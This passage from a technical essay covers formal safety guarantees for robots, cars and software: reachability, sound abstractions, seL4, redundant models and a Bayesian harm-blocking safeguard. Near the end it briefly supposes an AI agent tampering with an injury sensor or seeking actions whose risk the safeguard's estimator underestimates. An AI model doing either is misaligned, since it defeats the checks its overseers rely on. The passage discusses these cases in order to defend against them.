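They then doubled a setting in the software that controls the brake pressure. The pressure built up faster, and some measurements between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the test fell outside the old sets. After refitting with one new test, the sets enclosed that test's measurements, and the allowance for errors in braking torque rose from 0.27 to 0.73. The paper recommends that engineers widen W by judgement until they have data from a changed system, and accept that they have no statistical guarantee in the meantime.

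Conditions can change even more when engineers choose a controller because it performs well in the model. Liu and colleagues recorded about 33 minutes of movement by a six-joint arm. They treated every sampling instant as the start of a new test, giving 497,880 overlapping tests for each joint, and fitted six models of varying detail that all enclosed the data. For each model, they then searched by computer for the controller with the smallest tracking error. The controllers chosen using models that omitted communication delays corrected errors so aggressively that the real arm became unstable.

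Half a million tests had failed to refute these models, but a new controller then produced behaviour that refuted them. The original recordings contained no such behaviour, and reachset conformance does not guarantee that a real system is stable when its model is. Liu and colleagues therefore run each new controller on the arm, add the measurements to the data, refit the model and repeat until new measurements stay inside the model's reachable sets, which happened only for models that included the delay.

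### Learned models and controllers

Engineers can add a disturbance bound to a neural network that predicts a machine's behaviour, as they would to any other inexact model. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues did this for the brake's hydraulic unit, treating its internals as unknown. They trained a network with 16 hidden neurons on recorded pressures, then added disturbances inside the network and to its output until the reachable sets enclosed all the measurements. These sets were wider than those of a physics-based model.

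They also proved that if each component's model covers that component, connecting the models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop produces a model that covers the whole system. This let them join the network to a separate friction model without fitting a model to the whole brake, although the joint model's sets were wider again.

A neural network controller makes a reachability proof harder, because each step must enclose the network's output for every state in the current set. Software can compute this enclosure layer by layer, but the over-approximation then accumulates through the layers as well as over time.

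Engineers can instead leave the network unverified and check each action it proposes. The SARA shield, which Thumm and colleagues built for robot arms, appends a braking manoeuvre to each short movement that a controller proposes. It then computes everywhere the arm and any nearby people could be until the arm has stopped. The arm makes the movement if the check succeeds, and otherwise carries out the braking manoeuvre from the last successful check. An arm that starts at rest therefore always has a verified way to stop, and the proof doesn't depend on how the network chooses its actions.

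*SanDRA* (2025) applies a similar scheme to large language models that make driving decisions. Its software computes which movements the car can still make and always keeps a fail-safe manoeuvre available. The proof depends on other drivers obeying the traffic rules that the world model assumes, but not on the language model's judgement.

### Other people as a modelling choice

Engineers have to choose which behaviours of other people to allow in a model, because they cannot determine these by testing brakes or recording joint angles. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) describes two extremes. If the model allows every nearby driver to try to hit the car, it will predict a collision every few seconds in dense traffic. Assuming that other drivers are perfectly obedient makes driving easy, but the assumption is false.

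Set-based prediction lies between these extremes. The software computes all the space that another vehicle could occupy, then removes the parts it could reach only by breaking a traffic rule. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) gives the example of a road with a no-passing sign. Removing only the forbidden regions leaves more space than a law-abiding driver could use. A more careful computation gives a smaller set that still contains every legal behaviour, so the autonomous car has more room to plan.

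*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated reachability checks in test drives with a real vehicle. There are too many possible traffic situations to verify them all in advance, so *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) presents a framework that verifies each planned trajectory as the car drives.

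*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other people do within the traffic rules. The Technical University of Munich (2020), where the researchers worked, reported that the method prevented accidents in simulations of everyday traffic without making the car drive worse.

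Legal safety narrows the specification as well as the world model. It permits a collision with a pedestrian who crosses against a red light if the car broke no rule. This may assign blame fairly, but passengers and pedestrians also want protection from other people's mistakes. The car can stop relying on a rule once it sees someone break it, but by then it may be too late to avoid a crash.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns similar assumptions into formulas. Suppose one car follows another in the same lane, at speeds v₁ for the rear car and v₂ for the front car. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its reaction time t and then brakes at b₁ or more, while the front car brakes at b₂ at most. The rear car must keep a distance of at least

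> v₁t + at²/2 + (v₁ + at)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

If both cars travel at 30 m/s, with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b₁ = 5 m/s² and b₂ = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 55 m. The last term accounts for the distance the front car travels while braking. If that car hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, the term disappears and the safe distance is about 111 m.

Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, note that RSS assumes every vehicle makes the prescribed "proper response" to danger. They use the RSS distance formula only to define when two vehicles are dangerously close, a use that does not depend on that assumption.

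### When the bounds leave nothing to do

So far the delivery robot's model has assumed that people stand still. Suppose it lets them walk towards the robot at up to 1.6 m/s. A person can keep approaching until the robot has stopped, so the condition becomes

> 0.3v + v²/2 + 1.6(0.3 + v) ≤ 1.5

and the permitted speed falls from 1.46 m/s to just under 0.48 m/s. If the model allows people to run at 5 m/s, a runner can cover the whole 1.5 m during the robot's reaction time. No speed above zero then meets the condition, and the robot has to stay where it is.

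In a dense enough crowd, a planner that allows for everything each pedestrian might do finds every path unsafe. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the "freezing robot" problem in 2010. Standing still can also be dangerous, for instance if an autonomous car stops in a motorway lane.

Better computation can recover some of the lost performance without narrowing any assumption about people. Thumm and colleagues measured this effect for a robot arm that shares a table with a person. Six participants each spent three minutes on each of five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while cameras recorded their movements and the arm stood still. The researchers then simulated the arm working alongside each recording and compared how much work it completed under different safety methods. The figures below are averages for an arm with a sharp tool, as a share of the work it would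 have completed with no protection.

| Safety method | Contact with a moving arm | Work completed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop whenever someone enters a fixed zone | Forbidden | 6.8% |
| Stop only if the reachable sets of the arm and the person meet | Forbidden | 59.2% |
| Slow down enough for any contact to be safe for a trapped body part | Allowed at low energy | 82.3% |
| Use that strict limit only where the arm could trap someone | Allowed at low energy | 92.5% |

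Replacing the fixed zone with reachable sets raised the figure from 6.8 to 59.2 per cent under the same specification. The rest of the gain came from a weaker specification, which lets the arm touch people as long as the energy stays below thresholds for pain and injury. The weaker specification adds the premise that the person does not actively move into a harmful contact, and some of its thresholds assume that human skin resembles animal dewclaws.

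The team also measured the forces when the arm struck a sensor, running five trials for each combination of tool shape and body part. None of the forces exceeded its limit. These trials support the calculation of contact energy but do not test the assumed human speed of 1.6 m/s, because the team entered the person's position by hand.

People who deploy such robots may narrow the premises further to save time. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) used the same framework to assess a factory robot with learned components. The assessment covered hands, arms and torsos but not heads, because the robot works below a height of 1.2 m and contact with a head seemed unlikely. Meeting the limit for heads would have required slowing the robot near people from 70 to about 43 per cent of its nominal speed. The omission is reasonable for workers who stand upright,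 but the analysis does not cover a worker who bends down.

Engineers can also let the bounds depend on conditions that the machine measures as it runs, which helps more with uncertainty about floors than about crowds. The delivery robot, for example, would then slow down only when the floor is wet.

Trautman and Krause addressed this by modeling how people react. Pedestrians make room for one another, and a planner that accounts for this can find a way through a crowd that would otherwise seem impassable. The robot can then move, but its safety depends on people making way, which someone looking at a phone may not do.

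## Proving simple models against detailed ones

Engineers who allow a wide range of behaviour in a model still have to judge whether the range is wide enough. They can sometimes support that judgement by proving that the model includes every behaviour a more detailed model allows. The simple model is then a **sound abstraction** of the detailed one, and engineers can prove safety on the simple model, where the proof is easier.

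### Matching every move

Suppose the detailed model has states x, the simple model has states s, and a rule fixes which s represents which x. For a robot, s might record position and speed and ignore the temperature of the tyres. The simple model must meet the *simulation condition*, in which "simulation" means matching moves and has nothing to do with running a model on a computer:

> If s represents x, and x can move to x′, then s can move to some s′ that represents x′.

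Each starting state of the detailed model must also be represented by some starting state of the simple one, and any simple state s that represents an unsafe detailed state x must count as unsafe.

Safety carries down to the detailed system because the simple model can match each of its moves. The detailed system starts in x₀, which some starting state s₀ of the simple model represents. When the detailed system moves to x₁, the condition guarantees that the simple model can move from s₀ to some s₁ that represents x₁, and so on for later moves. If the detailed system reached an unsafe state, the matching simple state would be unsafe too. So a proof that the simple model never reaches an unsafe state also shows that the detailed system never does.

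Abstractions also compose. If a third model is a sound abstraction of the second, every move of the first model has a match in the second, which has a match in the third. Engineers can therefore build a long chain of models by proving one link at a time.

Dalrymple and colleagues write the condition as a formula:

> f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

Here f gives the moves of the detailed model, g gives the moves of the simple one, and a lists the representations of each detailed state. The operations apply from left to right. Any result of moving and then simplifying must also be a possible result of simplifying and then moving. In the paper, f and g return probability distributions, but the formula also works for plain lists of possible moves. For such lists, it agrees with the simulation condition if each detailed state has exactly one representation. If a state has several, the formula matches a detailed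 run to a simple one by working backwards from the last state. In that case, the simple model's safety implies the detailed model's safety only if every representation of a detailed starting state is also a starting state of the simple model.

Some properties proved for the simple model do not hold in the detailed one. The simple model usually allows extra moves, so it may show that the robot *can* reach its charger when the real robot can't. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022) notes that engineers who use the simple model to design a controller need a stronger relation, called alternating simulation. Any command the controller chooses in the simple model must also be available in the detailed one, and every response of the detailed system to that command must match a response in the simple model.

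### The delivery robot in three layers

The states in the most detailed model of the delivery robot might include the brake pressure, the load on each wheel and the coefficient of friction between each tyre and the floor. The engineers assume that the coefficient never falls below 0.105, whether the floor is wet or dry, and that the brakes use all the available grip. Under these assumptions, the robot slows at a rate of at least 0.105 × 9.8, or about 1.03 m/s².

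The second model treats the robot as a point with a position and a speed. After a reaction time of up to 0.3 s, the point slows at 1 m/s² or more. Every stop in the tyre model is also possible in the point model, because 1.03 m/s² is greater than 1 m/s².

The third model is a grid. Each cell covers 1 cm of corridor and a speed range of 0.1 m/s, and time advances in steps of 0.1 s. If the engineers limit the robot to 1.2 m/s, there are 12 speed ranges. A braking robot loses at least 0.1 m/s per step, so it drops by at least one range each time. In the k-th range from the bottom its speed is at most 0.1k m/s, so it covers at most k centimetres in a step. The reaction time takes up to three steps at full speed, and the braking takes up to twelve:

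> 3 × 12 + (12 + 11 + … + 1) = 36 + 78 = 114 cm

Rounding the starting position to a cell adds up to 1 cm, so the robot stops within 1.15 m. It detects people from 1.5 m, so the grid model is safe. The model has only a few thousand states, so an ordinary program can check them all. The point-mass formula gives a stopping distance of 1.08 m, so using the grid adds 7 cm to the bound. Because both links between the models hold, the robot in the tyre model also stops in time.

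Software can build such grids automatically. In *$S^3$* (Peper, Gast and colleagues, 2026), the software computes a set containing everywhere the system could be one step after leaving a cell, then lists every cell that this set touches. The result is a sound abstraction wherever the cell boundaries lie, provided that the detailed model's equations are known, deterministic and smooth. However, it may contain many moves that the detailed model cannot make. Smaller cells reduce these false moves but require more computation, so the method keeps the number of cells fixed and adjusts their boundaries.

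### Adding detail where a proof fails

Suppose the engineers had started with speed ranges 0.2 m/s wide. A robot that brakes from 1.2 m/s is moving at 1.1 m/s one step later, which is still in the top range. The grid does not record how long the robot has been in a range, so the model allows it to stay there indefinitely and roll into the person. The proof fails even though the point-mass robot would have stopped.

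Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced a way to repair such models in 2000, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. The verifier searches the simple model for a run that ends in an unsafe state. If there is none, the proof is complete.
2. If it finds one, the software tries to reproduce the run in the detailed model.
3. If the run is possible there, the engineers have to change the system or its limits.
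4. If it isn't, the software splits the simple states that allowed the false run, and the search begins again.

In the example, no point-mass robot can brake without slowing down, so the software splits the speed ranges until the proof succeeds. It never adds tyre temperature, because no failed proof depends on it. Microsoft used this approach to check Windows device drivers, where most of a driver's variables are irrelevant to any one rule. The procedure eventually ends if the detailed model is finite, but with continuous quantities it may never end.

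The software also uses the detailed model to determine which runs are false. A real robot braking on spilt cooking oil might barely slow down, but the software would discard that run as impossible because the point-mass model excludes it.

### Adding up small errors

Two models of a moving machine rarely agree exactly, so exact matching is often too strict. In 2007 Antoine Girard and George Pappas published a theory of approximate matching. *Symbolic Models and Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems* (2012) uses a version in which matching states may differ in their outputs by up to ε, and every move from a matched state must have a counterpart that leads to another match. The outputs of the two models then stay within ε of each other throughout a run. If the simple model always stays more than ε away from danger, the detailed model never reaches it.

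Along a chain, these errors add up. Suppose the robot's route planner uses a fourth model, a coarse map of the corridor. Positions differ by at most 0.05 m between the tyre model and the point mass, 0.10 m between the point mass and the grid, and 0.20 m between the grid and the map:

> 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.35 m

A proof that uses the map must therefore allow an extra 0.35 m between the robot and people. If the map gives a stopping distance of 1.08 m from 1.2 m/s, the engineers have to allow 1.43 m, which is still less than 1.5 m. The highest speed they can permit falls from about 1.46 to 1.25 m/s. Improving the map would recover the most speed, since halving its error gains twice as much as halving the next largest error. The 0.35 m does not include the difference between the tyre model and the real robot, which the engineers have to estimate from measurements.

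Each error must also stay within its limit for the whole run. Small differences can build up from step to step, as deviations do in a reachable set, unless a controller keeps correcting them.

For probabilistic models, the error can be a bound on how much the two models differ in the probability they assign to any event. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) surveys several methods of this kind. Proving that a risk is small requires a very accurate abstraction. Suppose the simple model puts the chance of a collision at one in a million, but the two models may differ by up to one in ten thousand. The guarantee for the detailed model is then slightly worse than one in ten thousand, and a better proof on the simple model can't bring it below one in ten thousand.

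### The seL4 chain

The best-known chain in software belongs to seL4, a small operating-system kernel that controls other programs' access to memory and devices. Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed its main proof in 2009. Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort "gargantuan": about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code. The chain now has four layers:

- The **abstract specification** describes what each operation of the kernel does, without choosing an algorithm.
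- The **executable specification** adds the data structures and algorithms.
- The **C code** is the program that the developers wrote.
- The **binary** is the machine code that the processor runs.

The 2009 proof linked the first three layers and assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed that assumption for a particular binary. Their tools used a detailed model of the processor's instructions to turn the machine code into logical formulas, and matched each function to the C code. This also reduced the need to trust the researchers' mathematical model of C, because the match would have failed if that model and the compiler had treated some piece of code differently in a way that mattered.

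The researchers could then prove properties of the short abstract specification and conclude that they also held for the code. They did this for integrity, which means that a program cannot change data without permission. Secrecy was harder because it involves comparing runs to show that an observer sees the same thing whatever the secret is. If a specification leaves a choice open, the code could make that choice based on a secret, and the specification would still allow each run. The team therefore had to settle such choices in the specification before a proof of secrecy would also apply to the code.

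The chain of seL4 proofs ends at a model of the processor. The proofs assumed that this model, some hand-written assembly code and the start-up code were correct. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre attacks, which extract secrets by measuring the side effects of instructions that a processor starts early and later abandons. The seL4 proofs did not cover timing, so they could not rule out such attacks.

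### Physics as the most detailed model

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this kind of reasoning from software to locks, motors and DNA synthesisers. They start from the idea that a computation can approximate any physical system. The main task would be to prove limits on the approximation's errors and use them to derive limits on what the machine does. They also suggest formalising the hierarchy of approximations that physicists already use. Dalrymple and colleagues describe such a hierarchy, in which a fluid consists of molecules, molecules of atoms, and atoms of elementary particles.

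*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's best theories seem completely accurate in certain conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. This is a good answer for ordinary machines, since bridges did not become less safe when Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's. Dalrymple and colleagues see a greater difficulty in the immense amount of computation needed to build and verify the models.

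A chain of models also needs a justified link between each model and the next. In a public exchange in 2024, Steve Omohundro and two others disagreed about whether science has these links. Omohundro cited the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the laws behind everyday life are already known. These are the Standard Model, which covers all known particles and every force except gravity, and general relativity, which covers gravity. They apply at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. In Omohundro's view, most engineering disciplines have a stack of models in which each layer justifies the one above it.

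Oliver Habryka, who runs an organisation that supports AI safety research, replied that science has a patchwork of local approximations. Engineers use different simplifications for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors. They often fit a model to measurements at the scale they care about, because this gives smaller errors than deriving the model from the behaviour of particles. If they have no good model of some effect, they overbuild the system until the effect no longer matters.

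Habryka gave the example of water freezing. An educated person who knew quantum field theory, the mathematics behind the Standard Model, but had never seen ice would have no idea how water freezes under pressure. They would not predict ice VII, for instance, a form of ice that occurs only at very high pressure.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued more narrowly that a computer of unlimited power would calculate the right freezing point for water from the Standard Model alone. Two very different ways of measuring the strength of electromagnetism agree to about one part in 10⁸, and an unknown effect large enough to change how water freezes would almost certainly have shown up in such measurements. By Byrnes's estimate, real computers could directly calculate the behavior of quarks in only about two protons or neutrons, and an oxygen nucleus has 16. Physicists therefore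 have to make several approximations to get from quarks to water, but they know what each one leaves out and can put it back to check.

Byrnes may well be right about what the laws imply, but a safety proof can use only what people can derive from them. Each link in the chain requires a proved limit on everything the simpler model leaves out, and long experience that an approximation works doesn't provide one. Byrnes accepted that Habryka was probably right about formal verification.

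Habryka also pointed out that the rules for designing bridges work for people who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could look for a design that obeys every rule and collapses anyway. An AI system that searches widely for cheap designs might find such a design by accident.

### Links that mathematicians have proved

Omohundro acknowledged in the same exchange that one important step, from individual particles to the statistics of a gas, had no general formal justification, and suggested adding it as an axiom. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) have since proved a version of this step in *Hilbert's sixth problem*. They start with hard spheres that obey Newton's laws and bounce off one another, and derive Boltzmann's equation, which tracks how many particles are at each place with each velocity. They then derive the equations of fluid flow from Boltzmann's equation.

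The theorem covers less than an engineer would need. It applies to very thin gases, in a limit where the number of particles N grows and their diameter ε shrinks while Nε² stays fixed. The particles start in random positions, so the result does not cover every possible starting arrangement. Deng and colleagues give an error bound for spheres of a definite size, but only if Nε² is much smaller than the square root of log |log ε|. For a cubic metre of ordinary air, Nε² is about three million and that square root is about 1.8. The theorem therefore provides no error bound for the air in a room, and it does not apply to liquid water, which is not a thin gas.

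Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AI agents at OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of fluid flow, can "blow up", meaning that the solution stops being finite. A real fluid consists of molecules and would keep moving, but the equations would give no next state to match it, so the simulation condition would fail. Engineers may never meet such a flow, but a chain that included these equations would still need a proof, or an assumption, that blow-up does not occur.

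Even the most fundamental layer lacked a rigorous definition until late 2026. Yang–Mills theory describes every fundamental force except gravity, but nobody had stated its quantum version in axioms that were proved to make sense. According to *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026), a physics blog post, physicists relied on well-tested approximations, which rarely caused trouble. OpenAI then proved that the theory exists. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to establish that its construction was Yang–Mills theory, so Douglas and colleagues devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. A chain starting from this theory would depend on their judgement that these were the right tests.

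### What the laws do not determine

Physics may predict how a tyre slides on water, but not whether someone has mopped the floor. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it also doesn't predict the state of human cells, on which a molecule's toxicity depends. People would have to infer such facts from observations and make cautious assumptions about what they don't know.

A proof can cover a whole set of starting states when the exact one is unknown. For the robot, the set might include every floor with a coefficient of friction above 0.105, and a technician can measure a floor to check that it qualifies. Comparable data on living things hardly exist. In 2024 researchers at Google and elsewhere published a map of about a millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes. A map of a whole brain at the same level of detail would take up about 1.4 million petabytes and would show one person's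 brain at one moment. Engineers could cover the unknown details by allowing every biologically possible state, but then hardly any drug could be proved safe, because some of those states belong to people with severe allergies.

### When a chain reduces the need for trust

If every link in a chain has a proof, people need separate evidence only for the most detailed model, including its starting conditions. This helps if that model is easier to test than the models it supports, or if many proofs can share it.

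A chain of proofs links seL4's abstract specification to its C code and then to a model of the processor's instructions. The processor's designer publishes a description of those instructions, many programs exercise them every day, and every verified program for the same processor can rely on the same model. Without the chain, people would have to trust that thousands of lines of C code match the abstract specification.

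Whether the delivery robot's engineers should trust the point-mass model directly or prove it from the tyre model depends on how many robot designs they have. To trust the point-mass model directly, they need evidence that the robot always slows at 1 m/s² or more, which they can collect in braking trials on wet and dry floors. To trust the tyre model, they need evidence about friction, wheel loads and brake pressure. For one robot in one corridor, the braking trials are simpler and test the premise more directly. A company with a hundred designs of different weights might prefer one well-tested tyre model to a hundred sets of trials.

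Proofs that share a model also share its mistakes. Spectre affected processors from several manufacturers, and any secrecy proof whose processor model left out timing missed the same vulnerability. Engineers can guard against this by testing the simple models too, even though the proofs make it seem unnecessary. In the grid model, a robot that brakes from 1.2 m/s always stops within 1.15 m. If the proofs linking the models are sound, a single recorded stop of 1.3 m from that speed would show that the tyre model has a false premise.

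## Using several independent world models

Proofs that share a world model also share its mistakes, so engineers may want several models that different people have written separately. How much this helps depends on how the engineers combine the models and how often all the models are wrong in the same situation.

### Requiring, weighting and voting

Suppose three models of the delivery robot's corridor differ only in how hard the robot can brake. The deceleration is 2 m/s² in the dry-floor model, 1 m/s² in the wet-floor model and 0.5 m/s² in the oil model, whose author once saw someone spill cooking oil there. With a reaction time of 0.3 s, a robot travelling at 1.4 m/s needs 0.91 m, 1.40 m and 2.38 m respectively to stop. It detects people from 1.5 m away, so it is safe in two models out of three.

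If the engineers let the majority decide, they will allow 1.4 m/s. A vote gives the right answer only when most of the models are right, so it fails when only one modeller has thought of a danger.

The engineers could instead weight the models by probability, for instance 90 per cent for the dry floor, 9 per cent for the wet floor and 1 per cent for the oil. The chance that the robot cannot stop in time is then 1 per cent, provided that the weights are right. A weaker guarantee needs only the weight w of whichever model is correct. That model contributes w times the true risk to the average, so

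> true risk ≤ average risk / w

If there is oil on the floor, w is 0.01 and the limit is 0.01/0.01, or 100 per cent. This limit is correct, because the robot cannot stop in time on oil, but it is not useful.

The most cautious rule requires the robot to be safe in every model, which limits it to about 1.08 m/s. This guarantee holds if at least one model covers the real behaviour, even if nobody knows which one. The rule in effect merges the models into a single over-approximation. However, the most pessimistic model determines the speed limit, so one absurd model can stop the robot altogether.

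A model also has to cover the whole run. Suppose the robot measures the floor's grip as it sets off and chooses its speed to suit. Each model assumes the grip stays the same, so the robot is safe in all three. If it sets off on a dry floor and meets oil halfway, none of the models describes what happens.

### The arithmetic of independence

Dalrymple and colleagues give the usual argument for redundancy. If two components each fail in at most one case in n, and their failures are independent, both fail together in at most one case in n². They suggest using this for a car that detects objects with several kinds of sensor, or for a group of AI models that look for malicious inputs. Three world models that are each wrong in 1 per cent of cases would, if their errors were independent, all be wrong in

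> 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one case in a million

Now suppose that a tenth of each model's errors have a common cause, such as a floor plan that leaves out a ramp and that all three modellers used. The common cause alone makes all three wrong in 0.1 per cent of cases:

> 0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ one case in a thousand

The combined model is a thousand times less reliable than the first calculation suggested. Correcting the floor plan would make it more reliable, but adding a hundred more models based on the same plan would not.

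### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence on programs decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification. The system runs all the programs on each input and uses the majority's answer.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 programs that students at two American universities, working separately, wrote for a simple anti-missile system. Each program decided from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. After each had passed the required 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

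Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input in about 127 of the million tests. Instead, this happened in 1,255 tests, including two in which eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. The programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounded numbers. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. A student with experience at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory made several of the same mistakes as others.

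Majority voting among three of the programs still helped. Such systems failed on average about 40 times in a million, compared with about 700 times for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the expected rate would have been about one in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

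### Why separate work produces the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs could fail together even if their authors never communicated. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², since neither influences the other. Averaging over all inputs gives

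> chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence would give only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which hardly ever happens.

The same reasoning applies to people who write world models. Suppose everyone models the ordinary 98 per cent of situations correctly, but each modeller has a 50 per cent chance of getting any of the other situations wrong. Each model is then wrong in 1 per cent of cases, as before. But three models are all wrong in 0.02 × 0.5³ of cases, or one in 400, even if the modellers worked separately and shared no floor plan.

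Adding more programs may also help less than it would if they failed independently. In one hypothetical example, Eckhardt and Lee assumed that a single program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs. A majority vote would then need 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

Voting becomes less reliable as the number of models grows when most modellers get a situation wrong. If 60 per cent of modellers overlook a danger, the majority of models will omit it 65 per cent of the time with three models and about 83 per cent of the time with 21. Requiring safety in every model works much better here because it fails only when all the models omit the danger, which happens 22 per cent of the time with three models and almost never with 21.

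Engineers can try to make the difficult cases differ from one model to the next. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that have to use different methods, so that each method has its own θ. A covariance then replaces the variance and measures whether the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

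For the robot, one team might derive a model from the physics of tyres while another fits a model to recorded stops. The physical model might leave out worn brake pads, whose effects would show up in the recordings. The fitted model might be wrong about a new type of floor that the physics covers. But neither team can calculate the covariance in advance. As Littlewood and colleagues note, even estimating θ for a single input would take many independently written programs.

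### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students argued that the 1986 result came from a careless development process and the small size of the programming problem. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, teams wrote six programs in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and found only one identical pair among them.

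In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They could find no evidence that the Los Angeles group had tested whether its programs failed independently. They also argued that the group's 64-page specification prescribed so many of the algorithms that the programs had little room to differ. A later NASA study, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. It used 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics preferred.

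This settles the statistical question fairly well for small programs written by students, but not whether several versions are worth their cost. Littlewood and colleagues report that systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single versions in every controlled experiment they knew of. Airbus used different versions of flight-control software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements. Using separate teams may therefore make errors in their world models more likely to be independent, but also make a gap in their shared specification harder to find.

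### Following the most cautious plausible theory

A safety rule that blocks an action whenever any conceivable model predicts harm would forbid almost everything, so engineers need a way to discard models that fit the evidence badly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose one in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A vote could overrule that member and approve a harmful action, but if the committee always adopts its members' highest estimate of harm, it will never underestimate the true risk.

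In practice some theories are more plausible than others. Bayesian statistics gives each theory a starting weight, called its prior, and then raises or lowers the weight according to how well the theory predicted each observation. The updated weight is the posterior. The proposed safeguard checks each action before an AI agent carries it out:

1. Rank the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest.
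2. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Find the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives for the action.
4. Block the action if that probability exceeds an agreed limit.

The main theorem gives an upper limit on α. Let p be the prior of the true theory, and let δ be the chance of error the engineers will accept.

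> If α < δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the figure in step 3 is never below the true probability of harm.

This covers every action at every time, and conditions may change as long as the true theory describes how they change. It works because the true theory generated the data, so the chance that its posterior ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ.

The guarantee can let very unlikely theories block actions. If the true theory has a prior of one in a thousand and the engineers want 99 per cent confidence, α must be below one in 100,000, so any theory with a posterior of one in 100,000 can block an action.

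Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which exploded if a payout was too high. The agent considered up to 1,024 theories of how the payouts worked. With a very small α, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely blew up the machine but won little. With a large α, it allowed most actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the safeguard performed much like a simpler one that averaged the theories' predictions. The experiment shows the trade-off between safety and winnings, but it does not show that extreme caution works better than averaging.

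Caution has a clearer advantage when the data cannot distinguish two theories. Suppose "harm" means in one theory that the robot has injured someone, and in another that the bumper sensor has recorded an injury. The theories make identical predictions while the sensor works. With a small enough α, the safeguard very probably keeps both theories until the sensor first fails. If tampering with the sensor counts as harm under the right theory, the safeguard can block the first attempt to tamper with it.

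Another obstacle is that nobody can compute exact posteriors over a rich set of theories, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate them. Those estimates would be part of the trusted base, and an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### When the true theory is missing

The theorem assumes that the true theory is one of the candidates and has a prior above zero. This assumption is almost never literally true, because the world is more complicated than any theory that people or computers can write down.

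Bengio and colleagues show that if the true theory is not among the candidates, then for independent observations under fixed conditions, the posteriors concentrate on the theories closest to the truth, as measured by how well they predict the data. The bound on harm then applies to those theories and not to the world. Suppose every candidate assumes that the corridor's grip never changes, while the real floor is dry on most days and wet after cleaning. The evidence will favour the constant level of grip that best predicts the recorded stops, and more recordings will make the safeguard more confident in that level, even though it may greatly underestimate the danger after cleaning.

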